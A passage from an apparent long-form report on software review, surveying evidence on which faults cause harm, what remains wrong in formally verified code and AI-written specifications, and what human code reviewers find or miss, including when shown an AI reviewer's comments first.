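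Often the mistake was trivial. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code was empty, only wrote to a log, contained only a note to finish it later, or shut down the whole cluster over something minor. Anyone reading those lines carefully could have seen the problem. In another 23%, a test that just ran the error-handling code would have exposed it. At AT&T, error handling made up only 3.3% of design and coding faults. The two samples come from very different software, so the contrast is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the warning that the common faults may not be the harmful ones.

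The trivial mistakes are also easy to find automatically. Yuan and colleagues wrote a small checker for them, Aspirator, and ran it on nine systems. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the bugs and bad practices it found. Finding harmful line-level faults therefore does not always require human reviewers. In the model's terms, *h* was high for these faults, but *e* was high only because nobody had been running such a checker. A team that leaves lines to automatic checks needs to know that those checks cover error handling.

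*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang et al., 2023) also supports reviewing interfaces. It estimates that about a fifth of 55 major incidents at cloud providers came from interactions between systems. That is a lot for one kind of fault, though most of the incidents had other causes. The paper then examines 120 interaction failures in open-source software. In one, the data-processing system Flink requested computing capacity from the resource manager YARN, and repeated the request whenever a response took longer than half a second. These requests piled up and overloaded YARN. The shop's double refund happens in much the same way.

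*The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) tabulates the causes of incidents at Google, using seven years of the company's incident reports. It lists software as the root cause of 41%, failures in the development process as 20%, complex system behaviour as 17% and deployment planning as 7%. "Software" could mean a fault at any of the four levels, so these figures can't be used to choose between them. The list of triggers is more helpful. New versions of a program set off 37% of the incidents and configuration changes 31%. Prokop likewise traced 16% of the aerospace incidents to configurable data. A wrong number in a settings file is about as low-level as a fault can be, and a reviewer who looks only at program code or only at designs would miss it.

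### Security flaws and the "goto fail" bug

Security writers often say that half of all vulnerabilities are design flaws and half are coding bugs. Gary McGraw, then at the consultancy Cigital, popularised the split in his book *Software Security* (2006). The estimate rests on consultants' experience and on remarks about Microsoft's own security work, not on a published count that others could repeat.

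Counts of serious vulnerabilities in some large products count against the claim that serious harm comes from the higher levels. Matt Miller of Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Google's Chromium project found the same share among 912 high or critical security bugs in its browser. Memory errors are mostly coding bugs by McGraw's definition.

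Two facts qualify that conclusion. About half of Chromium's memory errors came from code that used a piece of memory after the program had released it. To spot such an error, a reviewer often has to know how two distant parts of the program share an object, so the fault is partly in the interface. The most successful remedy was also a high-level decision. Google began to write new Android code in languages such as Rust, which rule out most memory errors. The share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and two decades of reading C and C++ line by line had not achieved anything similar.

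Still, one line can do serious damage, as Apple's "goto fail" bug did. When a phone opens an encrypted connection, it checks a signature to confirm that the server is genuine. Apple's code did this in a series of steps, each followed by an instruction, "goto fail", that made the program jump to the end if the step had failed. One of these instructions was repeated on the next line. The duplicate did not depend on any condition, so the program always jumped to the end before checking the signature. Because no step had failed by then, it reported success.

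Anyone who could intercept the connection, for example on a café's wireless network, could therefore pose as the user's bank or email provider. iPhones had the fault from the release of iOS 6 in September 2012 until Apple fixed it in February 2014. A review of the specification, the architecture or the interfaces would not have found it, because all three were sound.

Apple could have caught the bug automatically, either with a compiler warning about code that can never run or with a test server that presented a false signature. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who analysed the bug, pointed out that the usual compiler settings left that warning off and that such a test takes a lot of work to build. He thought reviewing each change as it goes in can work well against bugs like this. Such a review would be quick because the code that verifies signatures is short and a duplicated line stands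 out in a diff. The bug is a good reason to read the small amount of code on which security depends, but it gives little reason to read the rest.

### What the counts can say about agents

The findings about harm should mostly apply to code written by agents, because the damage a fault does depends on what the software controls. A skipped signature check, an empty error handler, or a mismatch between systems' assumptions about a delay is just as dangerous when an agent wrote the code.

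Agents may produce these faults at different rates than people do. Some line-level faults in the older counts come from slips of the hand or from features of the C language, and an agent writing in a newer language may produce few of them. Lutz traced interface faults to teams that did not talk to each other. An agent can read the code on both sides of an interface within minutes if it has access to both, but it cannot read an agreement that nobody wrote down. Developers at AT&T blamed an incomplete or omitted design for 25% of their faults and a lack of knowledge for 18%. An agent that gets two sentences of instructions may well know less than they did, so these causes could become more common. That is a guess, and only counts of agents' own faults can test it.

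Escape rates carry over even less, because they depend on each company's checks and on whether those checks miss the same faults. Prokop cites a study by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote several programs from one specification, and the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This suggests that overlapping faults are a general problem. The mistakes of copies of one language model may overlap even more, and we can't determine how much more by counting human faults.

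## What still fails in software proved correct line by line

In all the programs counted so far, any line could have been wrong. Formal verification nearly rules out such errors in the code it covers by proving mathematically that the code does what a specification requires. Verified software is therefore an extreme test of the claim that people should concentrate on specifications and interfaces once something else checks each line. If the claim is right, the faults left in verified software should be in its specifications and interfaces.

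### How a proof can hold for a wrong program

A specification in logic usually has a precondition, which states which inputs the code has to handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. A person or an AI writes a proof that the code meets the postcondition for every allowed input, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this work because a made-up step does no harm. The checker rejects the proof, and the agent has to try again.

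The guarantee still depends on things outside the proof, which researchers call the trusted computing base. These include the specification, the verification tools, and whatever the program runs on, such as libraries and the operating system.

Suppose the shop sorts its refunds by amount, and the specification requires only that the output satisfies y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. A function that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, and the checker will accept a proof of it. If the output must also be as long as the input, a list of zeros still passes. If the input and output must also contain the same amounts, ignoring repeats, the function could still turn refunds of €20, €20 and €35 into €20, €35 and €35. The specification must require each amount to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, which together with the ordering leaves only one possible answer. A test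 on those three refunds would have exposed all the wrong functions, so tests are still needed even when there is a proof.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers read the code and specifications, simulated lost messages and disk errors, and checked whether the prototypes had bugs known from other systems.

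| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the proving program had crashed |
| Boundary with unverified code | 11 | A server erased its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the rules by which the servers agree with each other, and programmers often get them wrong. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs. In a sample of 555 bugs that users and developers reported within a year in four similar unverified systems, only 12 (2%) were protocol bugs. Another 70% were in data storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked. Proving the most difficult part of a system correct may therefore leave most of the system's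 bugs in place.

The boundary bugs were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang. Verdi's code, for example, was written for network reads that always return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. These are interface faults, but a reviewer would have had to read the connecting code line by line to find them. The developers repaired one by enlarging a buffer, and an architecture diagram does not include buffer sizes.

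One crash even came from verified code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that Verdi's tools generated from proved code ran out of memory. The proof was valid, but it covered the function's results, not its memory use.

The gap in IronFleet's specification resembles the shop's double refund. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and the server has to recognise the repeat. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the verifier accepted the result. A coding agent could make the same change by accident, and the proof would still pass. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not count handling repeats as part of correct behaviour, a disagreement that no proof can settle.

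Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and nobody had lost data or money through them. The bugs were outside the proofs partly because a proof rules out the faults it covers. The more useful finding is that they were in the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. A person can read that much, and software can also test it. The researchers' toolkit detects 13 of the 16, although they built it after finding the bugs.

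### A verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version produced different output from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

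The C compiler CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its front end, an early stage the proof did not cover, that made it produce wrong code. Because of the first, a compiled program that checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value of 0 or 1 got the answer "no". Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. A later tool caught the oversized numbers.

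The middle stage of a compiler rearranges code to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in this stage of every other compiler they tested, but found none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. Their test generator, Csmith, does not produce programs with text strings or decimal arithmetic, so the tests did not cover everything CompCert can translate. The result is still strong evidence that proofs remove faults that ordinary testing misses.

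CompCert supports the case for high-level review less than the three distributed systems do. Its six front-end bugs were mistakes in how unproved code handled ordinary C expressions. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end, rather than by having people review more of the design.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Until recently, proofs of this kind took experts years, so very little software had them. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*).

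The formal specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many random inputs and watch for crashes. The project converted these tests automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but a proof checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

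EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library, and establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). They apply to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor that few ordinary computers use. The proofs concern the compiled program, so they do not depend on the compiler being free of the kind of fault that Csmith finds. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for proving compiled code on the more common x86 processors.

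A person still has to judge whether the fuzz tests use each library as real applications do, whether the model matches the machine, and whether "does not crash" is enough. The shop's refund function would pass a crash test, since it exits normally after paying €100 instead of €60. Absence of crashes is unusually easy to specify because it means the same for every program, whereas a rule about discounts applies to one shop. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs like the refund error as violations of implicit rules, which rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

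Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to a published standard, OpenNET reports. This proves much more than the absence of crashes, but it was possible because people had already agreed on the correct behaviour and written it down.

Software proved correct can still have bugs that the proof doesn't cover. A post quoted by jmason.ie (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program that its developers had proved correct in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two other bugs. One could make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the proof assumed to be correct.

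### Whether AI-written specifications say what was meant

If an AI writes the code and the proof, the specification is the main thing left for people to review. Increasingly, an AI writes that too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate one of the company's software kits in formal logic. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, accept that this is a good way to find bugs. But a proof about the AI's formal version of the code applies only to that version, so somebody has to check that the version matches the real program and the intended behaviour.

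In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve small programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from an earlier study. On one set of problems the verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. For these, the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the program would eventually stop, but nothing general about its answers. The prompt had not asked for postconditions, so the result is evidence against the acceptance rate as a measure, not against the model.

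Vempaty and colleagues also report a more worrying result. Their own system requires every proof to refer to a named specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs in one benchmark and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. The obvious explanation is that the specification missed part of the task, though they note that a failed test does not prove this.

Results were better in a study summarised by ScienceToStartup, where Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark, and 81.3% also satisfied the benchmark's own scoring. So current models can usually formalise a small, clearly described problem. Neither result shows how well they would handle an incomplete description, such as a shop manager's two-sentence request that leaves out discount codes.

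Existing code can also mislead a model that is writing a specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and a program that was sometimes wrong. When the program was wrong, some of the models' specifications were too weak to expose the fault, and others matched the program instead of the requirement. Konstantinou and colleagues saw much the same when models wrote tests after being given faulty code.

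A formal specification can also contain line-level faults. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote a precondition requiring a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list, when it should have allowed the two to be equal. This is the same kind of mistake as the shop's "fewer than 30 days", but in the specification. Code could then be proved correct and still fail when the two numbers are equal. In one of the two specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, a check named the wrong variable and so could never fail. Reviewers who move from code to formal specifications have less to read, but they still have to read it line by line.

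Tools can do part of that work. One method turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on answers known to be right or wrong. If it accepts a wrong answer, the specification is too weak. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) has a model split the task description into separate requirements and write such examples for each, so that a failure points to the requirement behind it. These checks depend on the quality of the examples, which the model may also get wrong.

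A tool by Fonseca and colleagues disables random pieces of code and runs the verifier again. If the proof still holds, the specification may not require whatever that code did, and a person then has to decide whether the omission matters. The tool needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function, to find IronFleet's missing requirement.

Giving people less to check also helps. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that one well-chosen invariant, a rule that must always hold for a component, can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. For the shop, the invariant might be that the refunds for an order never exceed what the customer paid. This rule excludes both the discount fault and the double refund, and a manager who has never read code could confirm it.

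People who review published proofs mostly look at what the proofs assume. The Ethereum Foundation did this for SP1, Succinct's system, which executes programs and produces evidence that it did so correctly. A contractor had proved the arithmetic and logic instructions correct, while Succinct took on those for memory and control flow. The proofs still assumed that the mechanism joining statements proved in different parts of the system was correct. Because this mechanism is an interface between parts, a list of the proved parts would not have shown that its correctness was only assumed.

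### What carries over to software without proofs

In the model of one review hour, a proof brings the escape rate of the line-level faults it covers close to zero, so nearly all the reviewer's time should go to the specification and the boundary. The results from verified systems fit that advice well. But most software has no such proofs and relies on tests and AI reviewers to catch line-level faults. Results from verified systems don't show how many of those faults tests and AI reviewers miss.

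A sound specification does not make up for unchecked code, either. Antithesis, which sells testing tools, reports bugs in implementations of Raft, a protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers still made mistakes in turning the design into code. A team that reviews only specifications, without proofs or strong tests, risks the same mistakes.

Such a team can still look for gaps in its tests by disabling code. Someone at the shop could remove the check for repeated refund numbers and run the tests. If every test still passes, the tests have the same gap as IronFleet's specification, and the next agent to edit that code could delete the check without anyone noticing.

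## What human code reviewers find and miss

The case for moving reviewers up a level depends on people being able to judge specifications and designs well. In the model of one review hour, this means that τ, the average time they need to find a fault, is small at that level. Researchers have rarely measured that time directly. They have mostly recorded what reviewers comment on, and have sometimes planted faults in a change and counted how many reviewers found them.

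Review comments show what reviewers do by habit. A reviewer who rarely mentions architecture may still judge it well when asked to, so finding out what reviewers can do requires separate evidence.

### Inspecting designs and code at IBM

IBM's formal inspections covered designs as well as code. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a team of about four people: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each studies the material alone. Then they meet, and one of them, usually the programmer, explains it piece by piece while the others look for errors. They write down each error but do not discuss how to fix it.

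Fagan tried inspections on part of a large operating system that three people had designed and 13 had coded. Inspecting the design saved a net 94 hours of programmers' time per thousand lines of code, and inspecting the code saved another 51. A third inspection, after each unit had passed its tests, took 20 hours more than it saved.

The designs inspected in Fagan's study were very detailed, so the larger saving from design inspection is not clear support for reviewing at a high level of abstraction. Each design statement became three to ten instructions of code, and the inspection checklist included checking whether all constants were defined and whether counters started at 0 or 1. A team working at that level would probably notice that the shop's refund rule said "fewer than 30 days". The design inspection also came first, so the code inspection could only find the errors that remained.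 The savings are in hours of repair and do not measure harm to users.

The insurer Aetna used the same two inspections on a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit tests found eight more, and none turned up in acceptance testing or in six months of use. About half of the errors were in the program's logic, and most of those were things the designers had left out. People can therefore find omissions, at least in a small program, when they have a detailed design and know what to ask.

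### What reviewers comment on

Today's reviewers usually work alone, without a moderator or a meeting. Most of the flaws they find do not affect what the program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, observed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and collected the records of 23 reviews by students, counting anything the reviewers agreed was a flaw. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the flaws at the company and 85% of those in the student reviews were evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or change without altering what it does now. Examples include a misleading name or a function in the wrong module.

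*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller et al., 2014) classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects, the code-quality toolkit ConQAT and the molecular simulator GROMACS. About three changes concerned maintainability for every one that concerned function, the same ratio as in earlier studies. Counting reviewers' comments would have been a less direct measure of what changed, because programmers ignored 7% to 35% of the comments, and 10% to 22% of the changes had no written comment behind them. The two projects were unusually disciplined, though. Of the more than 30 considered that claimed to review code, only these two had a record of reviewing every change.

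Many functional faults were gone before anyone reviewed the code, because developers at the company had already tried out their features and the students had run unit tests. These ratios therefore do not show that reviewers are bad at finding such faults. Evolvability defects can slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments with pairs of systems that did the same thing, in which adding features or fixing errors took 28% to 36% longer in the untidier system. Review also seems to prevent some bugs. Researchers studying the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK estimated that components with little participation in review had up to five additional defects after release, although this correlation could have other causes.

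Some evolvability defects also involve more than individual lines. At the company, 55% of evolvability defects concerned the structure of the code, and only about 10% concerned layout, such as indentation. Some reviewers wanted to move functions to another class or saw that a new class was needed. Mäntylä and Lassenius note that people could have found some of these problems in a design diagram. The company had reviewed its designs before coding began, but its developers still found design problems in the code. A team that stops reading code after approving the design would probably miss some such problems.

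Reviewers rarely comment on larger design problems. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* surveyed 873 Microsoft programmers and testers, and 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. It also classified 570 comments from real reviews. Only 14% were about defects, compared with 29% about improving the code in other ways. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, such as a wrong condition, and only six, about 1% of all comments, concerned high-level problems. One senior developer said that colleagues had commented on formatting while missing problems with security or the data model.

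*An Empirical Study of Design Discussions in Code Review* (Zanaty et al., 2018) found a higher share of comments about design in two parts of the cloud software OpenStack, 9% in one and 14% in the other, using a broader definition of design than Microsoft's "high-level" category. Low shares like these are hard to interpret because most changes don't alter the design. *The Impact of Code Review on Architectural Changes* (Paixão et al., 2019) avoided this problem by selecting changes that significantly altered the architecture of seven open-source systems. Developers discussed the effect on the architecture in only 31% of those changes.

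Reviewers often say nothing about architecture even when a change affects it. They may not notice the effect, or they may have settled the matter elsewhere. The LeadDev survey suggested that many also lack the knowledge to judge architecture, and telling them to review it would not give them that knowledge.

Tools could do some of the work that reviewers do now. The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* quotes a study of seven open-source projects that identified 116 types of defect in reviews and estimated that tools could accurately detect 38% of the defects. This would free some of reviewers' time, but the remaining 62% would still need a person or a better tool.

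### Security faults that reviewers miss

Review comments and the changes made during review don't show which faults reviewers overlooked. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) therefore compared two groups of reviews from Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. In 516 reviews, someone had pointed out a security fault. In another 374, reviewers had approved a change containing a security fault that developers had to fix later.

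| Kind of security fault | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer size | 65 | 17 |
| Bad handling of errors and exceptions | 58 | 22 |
| Missing or weak checks on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
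| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to check that data are authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues explain the pattern by how much a reviewer has to know to recognise a fault. Reviewers mostly caught faults visible in a few lines, such as a call to a dangerous function, and mostly missed those they could recognise only by running the code or understanding a larger part of the system. The faults they mostly missed include the use of memory after its release, which was common among the Chromium browser's serious security bugs.

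Faults in the coordination of parallel tasks do not fit this explanation well. Chromium OS reviewers caught most of them, even though such faults often depend on several parts of a program and Perry and Stieg counted race conditions as interface faults. Reviewers may have learned to be suspicious whenever they see two tasks sharing data. If so, the distance between related pieces of code matters less when reviewers can see a sign of where to look.

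The table does not give true detection rates, because Paul and colleagues found the successful reviews by searching comments for words such as "overflow" and "race", but found the failures by searching a bug tracker. A reviewer who objects to a dangerous function may prevent a fault that nobody would ever have exploited or reported, which would make reviewers look better on that row than they are. But such differences alone seem unlikely to explain why the ratio is 71 to 4 for unreleased resources and 3 to 62 for resources used too late.

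Reviewers were also less likely to catch a security fault when the change touched more directories. Each additional directory lowered the odds of catching it by about 24%. Reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a fault, perhaps because they had too many reviews to do or because colleagues sent them the harder changes. Reviewers did better when they and the author had reviewed each other's work before, which fits the idea that knowledge of the particular system matters more than practice in reviewing.

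These results give the claim mixed support. The faults that people miss most are often in interfaces and permission rules, so better human review at those levels would be valuable. But reviewers were bad at finding these faults when reading code as they normally do, and the claim holds only if they do better when they work from a specification or a design.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

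Reviewers find more faults when someone directs them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants, most of them working software engineers, a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The change contained two security faults. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly.

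One group received no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security. Two more groups also received a checklist; one group's had 22 questions, and the other's had seven relevant to the code change.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |

The checklists brought no significant further improvement, although they contained questions about exactly these two faults. Mentioning security was enough to change what people noticed. One participant in the group without instructions said they missed the logged password because they were "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". This is one person's explanation after the fact, but it suggests that a reviewer who concentrates on architecture may read past a dangerous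 line, a drawback that supporters of high-level review seldom mention.

Braz and colleagues had removed all other known problems from the change, so they cannot show whether people who concentrate on security miss other things. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment by Spadini and colleagues that is more encouraging on this point. Reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug did not become worse at finding other types of bug, and the comment reminded them of a kind of bug that developers do not usually look for.

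*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on directing people who review specifications. Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, looked for faults in two requirements documents. Some searched however they liked, others used a general checklist, and a third group used scenarios, which gave each team member one class of fault and a procedure for finding it. In the shop example, one person might search only for missing cases, such as a customer who paid less than the full price, while another searched only for amounts in the wrong currency.

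Teams with scenarios found more faults than the others. Their members were better at finding the faults their scenarios covered and no worse at finding the rest. The checklist was no better than searching freely, much as in Braz's experiment. The participants were students working on unfamiliar documents, whereas a product manager knows the customers, so the students' detection rates may be a poor guide to those at a company. The comparison between methods is more likely to apply there, and it suggests that "review the specification" is too vague an instruction.

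More elaborate guidance does not reliably help. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Gonçalves and colleagues compared free reading, a plain checklist and a checklist that led reviewers through the code in steps. The guided checklist helped more with a simple change and the plain one with a complex change, but they found no strong relationship between guidance and performance overall. Most of their participants had little experience of code review, and experienced reviewers may have less use for a fixed procedure. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how reviewers whom colleagues had recommended as very good reviewed real changes. It calls their strategies opportunistic, meaning that they adapted their reading to the change instead of following set steps.

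### File order, size and the 400-line rule

The position of code in a change also affects what reviewers find. GitHub and similar tools list a change's files alphabetically. Fregnan and colleagues found that, in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files near the top of the list received more comments than files near the bottom, even after they allowed for file size and whether the files contained tests.

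In an experiment, 106 participants reviewed a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. About half of them saw those two files in swapped positions. One bug was in a discount rule. According to a comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. When this file came first, 61% of participants found the bug, and when it came last, 36% did. The other bug was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program apply two shipping charges instead of one. Position made no significant difference to how many participants found this bug (52% when its file came first, 43% when it came last).

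Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them did not think the position of the bugs had affected them. Others often repeat the result on file position without its qualifications. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) says that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, but Fregnan and colleagues reported 64% lower odds of detection for one of two bugs. *Does Order Matter?* also notes that more comments on a file show more activity, not necessarily more effective review.

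The overall detection rates are more informative about levels of abstraction than the effect of position is. The discount bug is the same kind of mistake as the shop's "fewer than 30 days". Half of the participants missed it, even though the specification was on the screen a few lines above the code. A single automatic test with a customer at level 2 would catch it every time. More than half of the participants overlooked the missing "break", which resembles Apple's "goto fail" bug, as the researchers point out. A duplicated line like Apple's may stand out only to someone who is looking for it, so these figures are a reason not to rely on one reader for a line on which security depends.

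Reviewers have to keep more in memory to find a "delocalized" defect, such as the shop's double refund, because they can recognise it only by combining information from different places in the code. Baum and colleagues (2019) had 50 participants, mostly professional developers, review one small and two larger code changes with planted faults. They also tested the participants' working memory, which is how much a person can keep in mind while using it. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, participants with better working memory found more delocalized defects, but the association was weak for other faults.

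Baum and colleagues also found that reviewers were more effective on the small change than on the larger ones. This supports the general idea behind a popular rule that nobody should review more than 400 lines at a time. People usually trace the rule to Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), published by SmartBear, which sells a code review tool. The book draws on records of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers reported fewer defects per line when changes were larger.

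That is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody knew how many defects each change contained. Large changes may contain fewer per line, for example because developers moved or renamed a lot of code. A threshold of exactly 400 lines is also unlikely to hold for all software. Fagan recommended sessions of no more than two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that. At the 150 lines an hour he gives for operating-system code, a team would get through 300 lines in a session. At Aetna, teams inspected COBOL at 539 statements an hour, which would allow more than 1,000 statements in a session.

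Pace may be a better guide than length. The blog Entropic Thoughts, drawing on the 2010 book *Making Software*, reports that reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day, provided they read no more than about 50 lines per ten minutes. At that pace, 400 lines take 80 minutes. An agent can write 400 lines much faster, so a team that splits an agent's work into small pull requests will still run out of reviewing hours. In one experiment with professionals and graduate students, reviewers reported fewer false problems when researchers had split a mixed change into its parts, but they did not find more defects.

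### Reviewing with an AI reviewer's comments on the screen

In many projects, an AI reviewer now comments on a pull request before a person reviews it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects human reviewers. They planted 48 flaws, mostly evolvability defects and the rest functional bugs, in small Java and Python programs such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. Twenty-nine developers with a median of ten years' programming experience then wrote 72 reviews. They wrote a third without help, a third starting from a GPT-4 review, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers had written these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatic.

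| Starting point | Flaws reported per review | Planted flaws found (median) | Different lines commented on, all reviews together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| Complete review | 9.6 | about 100% | 407 |

With GPT-4's help, developers reported about four more flaws per review but found no more of the planted ones, which independent developers had rated as the most severe. GPT-4's reviews pointed out 42% of the planted flaws on average, and developers kept most of its comments but added little of importance. Without help, developers found half of the planted flaws in whole programs. If they had found half of the flaws GPT-4 missed, they would have ended up with about 71%.

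GPT-4 may have found the easy flaws and left the hard ones, which would explain part of that shortfall. But the locations of the comments suggest that its review also influenced where people looked. Developers without help commented on many different places, so three people reviewing the same program covered more of it than any one of them did. Those who started from GPT-4's review each commented on about as many lines as an unaided reviewer, but they mostly stayed near the lines it had flagged and so looked in the same places as each other.

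People who read the AI's comments first therefore start to miss the same faults as the AI, which raises the escape rate just as errors shared by tests and AI reviewers do. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automatic review only after they have submitted their own. This takes some extra time, but even a complete automatic review saved the developers in the experiment no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

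GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would find more of these flaws. The result with the complete review suggests how developers might respond. They rightly accepted practically all of its comments and still reported about as many other flaws as one would expect from a little searching of their own. The experiment does not show what they would do with a very good reviewer that misses one serious fault in a hundred. If they stay near the flagged lines, they will miss that fault too.

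The programs were also too small to contain much architecture, and developers did not need to know a company's rules. A reviewer asked to judge whether refunds may bypass the payments component might be less easily distracted by comments about variable names, or might see a long, competent list of comments and assume that someone has already reviewed the change.

### Whether an hour goes further on designs or on code

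The evidence on where an hour of human review does the most good is indirect. None of the experiments described here compared the harm from faults found by one group reviewing a specification and another reviewing the code for the same length of time. None used changes written by a coding agent.

Fagan's figures are the closest to such a comparison. At the standard pace for operating-system code, with four people, a thousand lines took about 99 hours of work to inspect and correct at the design stage and about 75 at the code stage. The net saving was about 0.95 hours per hour spent on the design and 0.68 per hour spent on the code. This difference is modest, comes from a single project, and would be smaller if the design had not been inspected first. Fagan's designs were also nearly code themselves, so the figures don't cover architecture.

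The experiments cast some doubt on the idea that reviewers mainly lack time. In Fregnan's experiment, people who spent longer on the review were not significantly more likely to find either bug. In Braz's, they were more likely to find the password in the log, but not the weak protection of stored passwords with MD5. Participants said they recognised MD5 because they already knew it was unsafe, and more time would not have helped those who did not know. Reviewers find such faults by recognising bug patterns they already know, much as a program that searches for known patterns does.

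Slower reviewers may also be less skilled, which would hide a real benefit of spending more time. Still, a single sentence about security raised detection of the logged password from 3% to 46%, and no plausible increase in reading time would have done that. For a shop with one hour for review, the choice between reading the specification and reading the diff may matter less than starting with a specific question, such as what happens to a refund when the customer paid with a discount code.

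## What AI reviewers and automatic checks catch at each level

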